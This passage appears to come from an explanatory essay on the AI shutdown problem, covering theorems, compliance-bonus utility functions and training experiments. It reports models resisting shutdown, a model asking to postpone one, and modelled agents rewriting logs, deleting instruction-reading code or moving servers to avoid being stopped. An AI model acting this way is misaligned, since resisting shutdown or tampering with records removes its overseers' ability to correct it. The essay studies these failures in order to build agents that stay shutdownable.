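The proof has a part for each feature. The agent won't choose OFF if carrying on has a positive value, because OFF is worth zero. It will choose REWIRE whenever it can. For example, if the largest genuine reward is 1 and each step counts for 90% of the one before, genuine rewards can total at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while a rewired reward of 2.1 per step totals 21. Finally, Nayebi adds a very rewarding state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and the agent goes through the catastrophe to reach it. Nayebi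 concludes that the agent breaks two of the five demands, the ones about not preventing shutdown and pursuing its normal work.

Much of this conclusion follows from how the environments are defined. REWIRE by definition gives more than twice the largest genuine reward, so the designer can't make good behaviour more attractive than REWIRE by rewarding it more. The catastrophes attract the agent because the reward function scores them wrongly, and scoring them correctly would remove that part of the problem. The part about OFF assumes that continuing to run is worth more than zero, which needn't be true if the reward depends on the current instruction and is negative for an agent that keeps running after an order to stop.

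The argument about rewiring also depends on the agent valuing the reward signal. The database agent values the state of the records, so if it overwrites its own score with 21, the records are still half moved and the outcome is still worth 2. The proposition describes a real risk for agents that pursue the signal, but it doesn't show that a utility function over outcomes must fail.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate scores, covering deference to the human, access to the off-switch, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, which is itself a single number, with weights chosen to make the safety scores dominate. In the one-round game where Nayebi first proves that the design works, the agent can only act, wait for the human or turn itself off, so it cannot rewire anything. The change of environment, as well as the separation of the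 scores, therefore helps explain why this design works despite the impossibility result.

### The cost of dropping a condition

Thornley's theorems can help a designer, because an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would stop the agent from interfering with the button. The answers are not both a clear yes for any of the conditions.

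| Condition to drop | Theorems that use it | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | First | The agent can't think even one step ahead |
| Better Chances | First | The agent can't act sensibly when outcomes are uncertain |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | A useful agent might break it, but it is hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | All three | A useful agent might break it, but it is hard to see how this would help |
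| Option Set Independence | All three | The value of shutdown has to move with the agent's other options |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | The agent needs an aversion that covers every kind of interference and is strong enough |
| Completeness | Second and Third | The agent can't prefer a longer run because it would achieve more |
| Patience | Third | The agent neglects work that takes time to pay off |

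Some of these conditions are controversial for reasons unrelated to AI. Thorstad notes that decision theorists have challenged Backward Induction, Transitivity and Option Set Independence as requirements of rational choice, but accepts them for the sake of argument. Even if a rational agent may break one of these conditions, the designer still needs a particular way of breaking it that makes the agent leave the button alone.

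According to Thornley, utility indifference, for example, breaks Option Set Independence. Suppose the best result the database agent could get by running is worth 6, so its compensation for shutdown is also 6 and it is indifferent between the two. If an option worth 14 then appears, the compensation rises to 14. The agent now prefers shutdown to the result worth 6, although neither has changed.

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to give the agent an aversion to interfering with the button, which violates condition 3. Training a sufficiently broad and strong aversion is difficult, but in theory a designer can simply forbid the agent to interfere.

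### Writing the prohibition into the utility function

We can add two lists of first actions to Soares and colleagues' two-step model, one for actions that count as preventing a press and one for actions that count as causing it. The agent must avoid every action on either list, shut down after a press, and otherwise do its normal work as well as it can.

It is easy to write a utility function that makes an agent both accept shutdown and avoid causing it. The function gives 1 to a history in which the agent takes the best first action that is on neither list and then responds correctly to the button, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly as required. The function isn't a counterexample to the First Theorem, because the utility it assigns depends on whether the agent interfered with the button.

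Somebody has to write the lists. A designer who knew every way to deceive an operator could forbid them all, but the agent may think of one that the designer missed.

Any method that always works must depend on what is on the lists. Suppose instead that a method builds the agent's utility function using only the function for its normal work and the function for shutting down. When both lists are empty, the agent chooses some first action, a. If a is then added to the list of actions that prevent a press and nothing else changes, a successful method must produce an agent that avoids a, as long as another action is available. But the method has the same inputs as before, so it builds the same utility function, and the agent chooses a again.

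The proof is correct, but it depends on being able to add the action a to the list and "change nothing else". This treats preventing a press as a label on an action, whatever the action does. In Thornley's model, an action prevents a press by making one less likely. If a didn't do that before and does now, the agent's beliefs about the consequences of a must have changed too. A method that uses those beliefs could respond to the change without a list of forbidden actions.

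The probability of a press can also be a misleading measure of interference. Suppose the database agent does something alarming and hides the operator's phone at the same time, so that the chance of a shutdown stays at one half. The agent has not interfered by this measure, but most operators would say it has. The designer still has to decide what counts as interference, either by listing actions or by finding a definition that handles cases like this.

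### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The most developed way to avoid Thornley's theorems is to drop Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives small improvements. Someone with no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon may still have none after the Oslo employer adds €50 a year, even though they would rather have the €50. If they had been indifferent between the jobs, the €50 would have made them prefer Oslo.

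In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if it shuts down at the same time in both cases. It has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many facts either contains. All 36 pairs in the fact-finding example are therefore gaps, whereas an agent with complete preferences has at most six ties. Neither half of the First Theorem applies, because both require the agent to prefer one outcome of the button press to the other.

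Here "preference" describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

No utility function can represent these preferences. A utility function would have to assign the same number to some short trajectory, a long trajectory with four facts and a long one with five, but also assign a higher number to the long trajectory with five facts than to the one with four. This proposal therefore changes the original question by trying to solve the shutdown problem with an agent that does not maximise a single utility function.

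Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent that chooses at random will also resist shutdown at random. They reply that outside simple test environments, an agent hardly ever chooses between a guaranteed short run and a guaranteed long one. Most of its actions leave some chance of each, so its resistance to shutdown depends on whether it will use resources to change those chances. They compare an agent that would do so to a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then spends money on biasing the coin. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour from capable agents.

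In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) call the resulting choice rule Neutrality+. For each possible run length, the agent works out an act's expected utility assuming its run has that length. It then adds up these expected utilities and chooses the act with the highest total. The probabilities of the different lengths don't enter the total, so the agent acts as though it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down.

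In the example with the log, leaving the entry alone is worth 2 if the operator shuts the agent down at noon and 10 if not, a total of 12. Rewriting the entry lowers each value by 1, so its total is 1 + 9 = 10. An ordinary maximiser preferred the rewrite by 8.2 to 6 because it made shutdown less likely. The new agent ignores that effect and leaves the log alone. An act that lowered both values by 1 but made shutdown more likely would also total 10, so the agent has no reason to provoke its operator either.

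This works only if interference has a downside for the agent. Suppose the agent could also work faster by moving to a server outside the operator's reach, so that a long run was worth 11. If a short run was still worth 2, the total would be 13, and the agent would move. Thornley and colleagues rule this out by assuming that whenever an agent can resist shutdown, it can also do something that allows shutdown, leaves the same lengths possible, and is better at one of those lengths and no worse at the others. The agent might find an equally fast server that the operator can reach, and avoid the effort of hiding. That assumption seems reasonable when resistance takes effort, but less so when resistance is a side effect of doing something useful.

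### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested the first part of this idea in gridworlds, which are small boards that an agent crosses one square at a time. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The board has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

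The agent plays the same board many times without being able to tell which attempt it is on. Each time, it earns the share of the available coin value that it collected, given the length of run it chose. The researchers then multiply this reward by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the number of the attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen that length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier on the second attempt is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. Because the agent can't remember its first choice, it can't plan to alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect the best coins available at that length, and the researchers prove that every optimal policy has this form.

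They measured each agent's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is how random its choice of length is, from 0 if it always chooses the same one to 1 for an even split between two. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, each for 131,072 runs. The new agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. The ordinary agents averaged 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and learned to press the delay button almost every time.

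The method doesn't require the designers to balance the rewards for the two lengths exactly. When one coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5. But 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chose one length 89% of the time would score about that.

Those agents learned each board separately. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 boards, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 boards that were not variants of any they had seen. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.742 for usefulness under both algorithms, while ordinary agents scored 0.667 under PPO and 0.635 under A2C. For neutrality, the new reward produced scores of about 0.75 under PPO and 0.77 under A2C, while ordinary agents scored zero. The researchers had not expected the gain in usefulness, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents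 from fitting the training boards too closely.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the problem. In 1,000 test cases, the retrained model took the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times. The ordinary version took the long option every time.

All of these tests measure whether an agent chooses randomly between guaranteed outcomes, but the safety argument depends on the agent refusing to give anything up to change the odds. Cullen and colleagues made a first attempt to test this with 100 prompts in which a model could influence its human overseer. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the retrained one 47% of the time. That is a large drop, but Neutrality+ requires an agent never to take the worse option, and 47% looks more like random choice. The model may have learned to choose randomly even when one option is worse.

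A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests of two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in unfamiliar situations where they could pay to influence when they shut down. In these tests, training cut the average probability of paying by about half. Qwen's probability was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, this was true on 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

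This is better evidence, because the models now usually turn down the option that leaves them worse off. But a probability of 0.30 is still high for a safety property. If an agent had ten separate opportunities to interfere and took each with that probability, it would interfere at least once about 97% of the time.

### The price of not preferring a longer run

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much, and compares them to someone who reasons against paying taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for it, they would rather have kept the money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each length of run, but ignores that it could achieve more by choosing a longer run.

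In Thornley and colleagues' gridworld, an agent that always presses the delay button collects a coin worth 3. A neutral agent collects 3 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. If the coin worth 3 were worth 1,000 instead, the first agent would collect 1,000 and the neutral one an average of 501. The loss has no upper limit, as Thorstad points out, although with two possible run lengths a neutral agent still gets at least half of what the better length offers. Both agents would score 1 for "usefulness", because that measure is conditional on the length of the run.

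Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They adopted it because an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference they are trying to remove. They also expect the loss to matter less outside gridworlds, where an agent following Neutrality+ would still plan, work and weigh risks like any other, except that it would treat the time of its shutdown as beyond its control. In return, the designers get protection even if they have given the agent the wrong goals, because it would still have no reason to give anything up to keep running. The length of a run is easy to observe, so trainers can reward neutrality accurately even when they can't tell whether the agent's work is good.

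The agent's lack of preference about how long it runs does little harm when the operators keep it running, because they can give it a longer run by leaving the button alone. It does more harm when the agent has to keep itself running. Suppose the database agent's power supply is failing and a power cut would count as a shutdown. Switching to the backup would lower its task value by 1 however long it runs. Doing nothing totals 2 + 10 = 12, and switching totals 1 + 9 = 10, so the agent leaves the failing supply connected, even if its operator has told it to keep running.

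## What changes when the value of shutdown depends on the instruction?

The proof that no fixed value works has a second half, which constructs a utility function that does work. It keeps the pairs [a, x], where a is 1 for off and 0 for on, and x is the task result. But the number for being on or off now depends on a*, the human's current instruction:

u([a, x] | a*) = I(a* = 0) × u₀(a) + I(a* = 1) × u₁(a) + v(x).

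The vertical bar means "given". I(...) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so u₀ counts only when the human says to keep running, and u₁ only when the human says to shut down. Their values are

u₀(0) = γ, u₀(1) = 0, u₁(0) = 0, u₁(1) = γ.

The agent always gets the task value, v(x). It also gets γ, the compliance bonus, whenever a matches a*.

| Instruction | Agent on (a = 0) | Agent off (a = 1) |
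|---|---|---|
| Keep running (a* = 0) | v(x) + γ | v(x) |
| Shut down (a* = 1) | v(x) | v(x) + γ |

The bonus has to be larger than m, the difference between the best and worst task values. If it is, the function meets all three demands.

For D1, suppose the human says to shut down. BLOCK leads to some pair [0, x], worth v(x). The alternatives leave the agent off with task result o or y, worth v(o) + γ or v(y) + γ. BLOCK is worse than both if γ is greater than both v(x) − v(o) and v(x) − v(y). Neither difference can exceed m, so a bonus γ larger than m is enough.

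For D2, suppose the human says to keep running. CAUSE is then worth v(y), while the alternatives are worth v(o) + γ and v(x) + γ. The same argument applies.

For D3, if the instruction is fixed, replacing one task result with another changes the utility by the difference between their task values, whether the agent is on or off. Going from disobedience to compliance with that instruction adds γ, whatever the task result.

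The formula in the main text is correct, but the last line of the printed proof swaps two of the constants. With them swapped, an agent told to keep running would get the bonus for being off, so it would always shut itself down.

### The database agent with a bonus of 9

The database agent's task values are 2 for half-moved records and 10 for fully moved ones, so m is 8 and a bonus of 9 is large enough.

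| Instruction | On, half moved | On, fully moved | Off, half moved | Off, fully moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 11 | 19 | 2 | 10 |
| Shut down | 2 | 10 | 11 | 19 |

In each row, complying is worth 11 or 19 and disobeying is worth 2 or 10, so the worst way of complying beats the best way of disobeying by 1.

That is enough to handle the two cases that no fixed value could. If the operator tells the agent to shut down halfway through the move, stopping is worth 11 and finishing is worth 10, so it stops. If the agent is stuck and the operator tells it to keep running, staying on is worth 11 and shutting down so that an engineer can finish is worth 10, so it stays on. With a bonus of 7, the upper layer would start at 9, so the agent would disobey in both cases. With a bonus of 8, it would be indifferent, but D1 and D2 require disobedience to be worse.

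If an act leads to a gamble between these task results, its expected task value still lies between 2 and 10, so the same bonus is large enough. This holds only if the agent is certain what the instruction is and whether each act leaves the agent on or off. If the agent takes on more tasks, m grows and the bonus has to grow with it.

The agent's choice in each row depends only on the differences between the values in that row. A designer could replace the bonus for complying with a penalty of 9 for disobeying, or use a bonus of 9 for one instruction and 50 for the other, without changing how the agent responds to either instruction. These versions can lead to different behavior only if the agent can influence which instruction it gets.

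### Two goals that share a task

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, describes the aim as an AI that follows an "on-goal" until someone presses the button and an "off-goal" afterward. The two rows of the table fit that description. In Soares and colleagues' simple version, however, the agent stops caring about its ordinary work after a press, while here both goals include the task value.

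An advantage of this is that an agent told to shut down still prefers 19 to 11, so if it has two equally quick ways of stopping, it picks the one that leaves the records in better order.

It also creates a loophole, because the model does not represent time. Suppose the operator tells the agent to shut down at noon, and the agent spends another three hours moving the records before turning itself off. If "off" only means that the agent ends up off, this outcome is worth 19, while stopping at noon is worth 11. The agent would therefore finish moving the records first and still get the bonus. Trained models sometimes do something similar. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

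The designer can close the loophole by defining a = 1 as being off within a set time after the instruction arrives. Running until three o'clock then counts as BLOCK and is worth at most 10. The time limit has to allow for a safe stop, since cutting off a database in the middle of writing a record may be worse than letting it run for another ten seconds.

### What "status quo" means

In the model, the "status quo" is the pair [a*, o], which can be the opposite of how things are now. At noon the database agent is running. If the operator tells it to shut down, a* becomes 1, so the agent is off in the "status quo". "Doing nothing" then means shutting down, and continuing to run is BLOCK.

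The term comes from a simpler game about an AI assistant, in which o is what the human has chosen to do, such as refunding a customer immediately. The assistant can leave that choice alone or replace it with something it thinks the human would like better. The shutdown model adds a* and assumes it matches the human's command. So the status quo is what happens if the agent leaves the human's decisions alone, including whether it should be running.

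Defining a* differently would produce a different agent. If a* recorded whether the machine was running at the moment of choice, a running agent would get the bonus for continuing to run. At noon it would get 19 for finishing and 2 for stopping, whatever the operator said. If a* recorded what the operator usually wants, an agent that had run undisturbed for 300 days would get the bonus by ignoring the first order to stop.

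A standing instruction needs rules for when it persists and when it ends. Operators do not repeat "keep running" every minute, so the last instruction has to stay in force when they say nothing. Restarting the agent also has to cancel the old order to shut down. Otherwise a* would still be 1, and the agent would turn itself off again.

### Is this still one utility function?

We can write the two rows of the table as one utility function by making the instruction part of the outcome. The agent then values the triple [a*, a, x] instead of the pair [a, x]. Each of the eight numbers in the table belongs to a different outcome and stays fixed. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, which was about functions that give a pair the same number under both instructions.

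In the dinner example, the gourmet has no fixed ranking of wines but can have a fixed ranking of whole meals. The instruction corresponds to the main course, and being on or off corresponds to the wine.

With the redescription, the function is no longer additive across everything the agent values. An additive function would give one number to the instruction, one to being on or off, and one to the task result. The agent can't choose its current instruction, so the first number wouldn't affect any choice, and being off would have the same value under every instruction. The agent's preferences also fail Ng's condition, the test for additive utility described earlier. The agent prefers "told to shut down, off" to "told to shut down, on", and "told to keep running, on" to "told to keep running, off". Each instruction and each switch position appears once on the preferred side and once on the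 rejected side, so an additive function would have to give the two sides equal totals, but these preferences require the preferred side to have a higher total. D3 now holds only within a row.

Another drawback is that outcomes in different rows become comparable. With two separate functions, 19 in the first row can't be compared with 11 in the second, just as 19 kilograms can't be compared with 11 metres. With a single function, 19 is better by 8, so the agent can have a preference about which instruction arrives.

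Redescribing outcomes also means that we learn less from knowing that an agent maximises a utility function. If the day of the week is part of the outcome, an agent that obeys shutdown orders except on Tuesdays also maximises a utility function. The design's safety therefore depends on what the designer includes in the outcome and how well they define it.

Making the value of shutdown depend on the instruction can demand a lot of the designer. The function described earlier that gives 1 to correct histories and 0 to all others comes from another forum post, *only a hack can solve the shutdown problem*. The function works only if the designer can say which acts count as interfering with the button.

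The compliance bonus requires less, because the human has already given the instruction by the time the agent chooses. The designer still has to define what counts as an instruction, so that a line of text planted in a customer's record doesn't set a* to 1. The designer also has to define what counts as off, so that an agent can't collect the bonus while a copy of it finishes the job on another server.

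### The dog that drops what it is eating

Thorstad thinks a request can have a similar effect on agents whose designers never gave them a bonus for complying. The dog from the earlier example has an *unconditional* preference for eating what it picks up, which it acts on if nobody says anything. It also has a *conditional* preference for dropping what it picks up if its owner tells it to.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's First Theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody asks the agent for anything before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The agent takes the request into account and then faces the same choice about the button. This added step may change two things.

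One is what the agent believes, since a request is evidence that carrying on may end badly. With the earlier values of 9.2 for carrying on, 2 for stopping and −100 for a wrecked database, a chance p of a wreck makes carrying on worth

9.2 − 109.2 × p,

which is less than 2 once p is above about 6.6%. The agent will then stop, and will even help the press along, without any change to its utility function. Thorstad connects this to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach in which a machine learns what people want from what they do.

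Whether a request moves p that far depends on the operator's record. Suppose the agent starts with p at 1% and thinks the operator would ask it to stop in 90% of cases where a wreck is coming and 10% of cases where none is. A request then raises p to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, and the agent stops. If the operator instead interrupts 30% of harmless runs, a request raises p to only about 3%, and the agent carries on. Every false alarm makes this agent less likely to obey the next request. Thorstad suggests letting people express how worried they are, but this wouldn't help if they expressed the same level of worry every time.

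A request also changes the agent's choice, because preventing the button press now means defying the person who made the request. An agent that cares about human wishes can be indifferent to tampering with the button when nobody has made a request but dislike doing so after someone has. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, one of the theorem's six conditions.

This second reason is a context-dependent utility. If defying a request lowers the agent's utility by k, carrying on is worth 9.2 − k, and the agent stops when k is greater than 7.2. So k has the same effect as γ, but a designer deliberately sets γ above m, whereas k is however much the agent happens to care.

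Experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, suggest how much k might vary. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. o3 and GPT-5 behaved much like the dog, though these models are now a generation or more old.

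It is less clear which of Thorstad's reasons motivated the models. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining *how* to shut down. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also worked. Neither message mentions danger, so the models probably did not shut down because they thought it was risky to continue. They may have cared about complying, or they may have been unsure what the researchers wanted.

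### An agent that cares little for human wishes

Suppose the database agent would give up only 0.5 units of utility to respect its operator's wishes, so k is 0.5. The second reason for obeying is then far too weak, but the first may still be enough, depending on what the operator fears.

Suppose the operator asks the agent to stop because they fear the move will wreck the database. If the agent believes the warning, it will stop because it values the records, even if it has no regard for people. But suppose the operator has instead noticed that the move will expose customers' home addresses. The records will still be in perfect order afterwards, and the task value measures only that. Even if the agent believes the warning, it gets 9.2 − 0.5 = 8.7 for carrying on and 2 for stopping, so it carries on. With a compliance bonus of 9, stopping would be worth 11, and the agent would stop even if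 it didn't care about privacy.

Thorstad accepts that both reasons lose their force if agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. But Thorstad wants people who expect such agents to argue for that assumption, and points out that it goes well beyond Thornley's theorem. Thorstad also limits the problem to existential catastrophes, which would ruin many goals, including selfish ones, so the operator's fears are more likely to resemble the wrecked database than the leaked addresses.

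Thornley, by contrast, treats the shutdown button as a fallback in case training gives an agent the wrong values. An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down on request, so nobody would need a separate solution. But human preferences are too complex for a simple formula to capture, and developers create the most capable systems through a huge automated process of trial and error whose results they don't understand well.

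Thornley adds that an agent could learn the right values and still have no reason to obey. Training might make it want the particular things that people wanted at the time, instead of whatever they want now. Suppose the company wanted its records moved when it trained the agent, but has since decided to keep the old database. An agent that values the move for its own sake will see the order to stop as an obstacle.

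Designers could try to train the agent to respect shutdown requests. In Thornley's example, the trainers put the agent where it can stand in a doorway and block someone's access to the shutdown button, and they give it less reward when it does. After enough training, it always leaves the doorway clear. It may have learned to dislike interference in general, or only to stay out of the doorway. In the second case, it might still build a decoy button, talk the operator out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block the doorway.

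The aversion could also be broad enough but too weak. Suppose training leaves the agent with the equivalent of a bonus of 9, which is enough for every task it has met. Then it gets a task where it can also move a second database, for a total task value of 14. Stopping with the first set of records half moved is worth only 2 + 9 = 11, so the agent ignores the order.

Thorstad replies that designers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which is the point in dispute. This is right about the First Theorem, which doesn't show that agents will ignore people who ask them to stop. But it is a poor reason to rely on the agent's general goodwill for compliance. An operator is most likely to order a shutdown when the agent's values or beliefs have turned out to be wrong, and Thorstad's two reasons for obeying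 depend on those values and beliefs.

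## Would such an agent try to change the instruction?

The compliance bonus determines what an agent does once the human has set the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that an agent planning over time may give something up now so that it can manipulate its shutdown button later.

The following derivations, which are not in the paper, let the agent move first. At eleven o'clock the database agent has been instructed to keep running. At noon the operator will read the log and either repeat that instruction or order a shutdown, and the agent will obey. The numbers come from the earlier log example, plus a bonus γ of 9. The records are worth 10 or 2, and rewriting the log lowers either value by 1 but cuts the chance of a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1.

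The formula for the bonus doesn't specify which of the two instructions counts. Suppose the operator orders a shutdown at noon and the agent is off by half past twelve. It has followed the noon instruction but gone against the one from eleven. When the agent acts at noon, the designer wants the noon instruction to count. It is still unclear how the agent should value that outcome at eleven, while it is deciding what to do about the log.

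### Judging by the later instruction

Suppose the agent values each outcome by the instruction in force when it happens. It expects to comply either way, and so to receive the bonus. Leaving the log alone is worth 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 11 = 15 and rewriting it is worth 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 = 17.2, so the agent rewrites the log.

The gap of 2.2 is exactly what it was for the agent with no bonus at all. If q is the chance that the agent goes on running, leaving the log alone is worth

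q × (10 + γ) + (1 − q) × (2 + γ) = 2 + 8q + γ,

and rewriting it is worth 1 less at its own, higher value of q. The bonus appears once in each total and cancels. A bonus of 9,000 would leave the gap at 2.2. Strict priority for compliance doesn't help either, for the reason given earlier: both acts tie on compliance, so the task decides.

If the task values are swapped, so that running is worth 2 and shutting down is worth 10, the agent wants to be told to shut down. Leaving the records alone is still worth 15, but corrupting them to raise the chance of a shutdown order to 0.9, again at a cost of 1, is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Both results follow from Soares and colleagues' two theorems, since complying with one instruction is worth 8 more than complying with the other.

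Arbital's *Utility indifference* treats this as a general problem with goals that depend on something the agent can influence. A designer who wants an agent to learn from what people tell it has to make its goals depend on what they say, which gives the agent a reason to influence what they say.

The bonus can even increase the agent's incentive to rewrite the log if one instruction is harder to follow than the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a forgotten copy of the agent keeps running after a shutdown order, which would forfeit the bonus. Shutting down is then worth 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2 instead of 11, and the advantage of rewriting the log grows from 2.2 to 2.92.

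Still, the bonus protects the agent's obedience. Suppose the agent could delete the code that reads new instructions, losing 1 unit of utility, and keep running whatever the operator said. Its expected utility would be 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is less than 15, because half the time it would be disobeying an order. The agent therefore keeps the code and falsifies the log.

This protection depends on the agent having one fixed rule that takes the instruction as an input. If a new instruction replaces the agent's whole utility function, and the agent judges the future by whatever function it will have then, it can do better by installing a function that is easy to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) call such agents "hedonistic" in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and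 uses it to set its own utility to 1 for every outcome, which leaves it no reason to play well.

### Judging by the present instruction

The designer could instead have the agent value the whole future by its current instruction. At eleven that instruction is to keep running, so being off at half past twelve earns no bonus, even if the operator has ordered a shutdown by then. Leaving the log alone is worth 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 2 = 10.5, and rewriting it is worth 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 1 = 16.3.

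The gap is now 5.8, and it depends on the bonus:

2.2 + 0.4 × γ.

The 0.4 is how much rewriting the log lowers the chance of a shutdown. With a bonus of 100, the gap is 42.2. Raising γ to make the agent more obedient at noon therefore also gives it a stronger motive at eleven to prevent the order. If compliance has strict priority, the agent will sacrifice any amount of task value to do so.

A large enough bonus outweighs the task here. With the task values swapped, shutting down would be better for the records, but an agent with a bonus of 20 still acts to make shutdown less likely, because reducing the chance of a shutdown to 0.1 is worth 19.8 and leaving things alone is worth only 16.

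This agent also has a reason to delete the code that reads new instructions:

| Act at eleven o'clock | Value if the later instruction counts | Value if the present instruction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the log alone | 15 | 10.5 |
| Rewrite the log | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| Delete the code that reads instructions | 13.5 | 18 |

The last figure in the table is an example of goal preservation. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent will usually protect its goals from change, because its present goals are more likely to be met if its future self still has them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a proof for agents that judge changes to themselves by their present utility function and make a change only if it is a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop the strict-improvement condition. They prove that an agent that foresees how a modification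 will change its behaviour, and judges the result by its present utility function, will make only modifications that leave it acting well by that function.

They present this as a safety result, and it is one for the chess program, which would see that a version of itself with a utility of 1 for everything would lose at chess. But they also note that such an agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistaken utility function. For an agent whose utility is tied to the eleven o'clock instruction, the noon order is such a correction.

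*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows the same contrast in a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's makers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. Two squares also let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

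An ordinary reward-maximising agent collects whatever reward the function in force at each step gives, so it corrupts its instructions by setting both rewards to +1 and gathers everything. If an agent instead judges the future by its present function and foresees that a new function would change what it does, it stays away from the user and the squares to avoid new instructions, and keeps gathering rocks.

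Choosing a different moment may not remove the difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what their users want. In one example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted he rates each later one at +100. If his rating at each moment counts, converting him gives a positive total from the third video on. If only his initial preferences count, the recommender leaves him alone, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it pulls him back whenever he begins to lose interest. The paper compares eight such rules, including ones based on his final preferences or on how his preferences would have developed without the system. Each rule either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious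 to be of much use.

### Planning as though the instruction will not change

The third agent in the gridworld paper gathers diamonds as its makers intended. Like the agent that avoids the user, it judges the future by its current reward function. But it plans as if it will keep acting on that function, so it has no reason to avoid the user. When the function changes, the agent follows the new one.

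For the database agent, this means that at eleven it plans as if it will keep running after noon whatever the operator says. Leaving the log alone is then worth 10 + 9 = 19 and rewriting it is worth 18, so the agent leaves it alone. At noon it reads the actual instruction and obeys it.

The method gives the agent a false forecast of its own behaviour, and it has drawbacks. The agent doesn't prepare for a shutdown, so at ten to twelve it may start a step that will ruin a table if interrupted. It also has no reason to preserve its own obedience. If deleting the code that reads instructions would free enough memory to improve the task result by 0.1, the agent values this at 19.1 and does it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call agents of this type "ignorant" and prove that they are indifferent to modifying themselves, which means they could do so by accident.

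Everitt and colleagues also require, in the gridworld paper, that the reward function be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. A shutdown order often isn't private. If the operator's order cuts the power directly, the agent can't plan as if it will keep running afterwards, and its values go back to 10.5 for leaving the log alone and 16.3 for rewriting it. So this kind of planning suits an off-switch that the agent operates itself better than one that works without its cooperation.

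A designer may end up with one kind of planning without choosing it. The gridworld paper cites analyses of two standard training methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, so it may naturally ignore changes to the agent's reward. SARSA values a situation by the action the agent will actually take, and some variants may plan for such changes.

The paper also discusses agents that judge the future by the instruction the user *would have* given if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, which the agent can't influence. For the database agent, that could be what the operator would have said at noon after reading an untouched log, so rewriting the log no longer changes which instruction counts. Even if the agent could work out what the operator would have said, rewriting is worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 14, against 15 for leaving the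 log alone.

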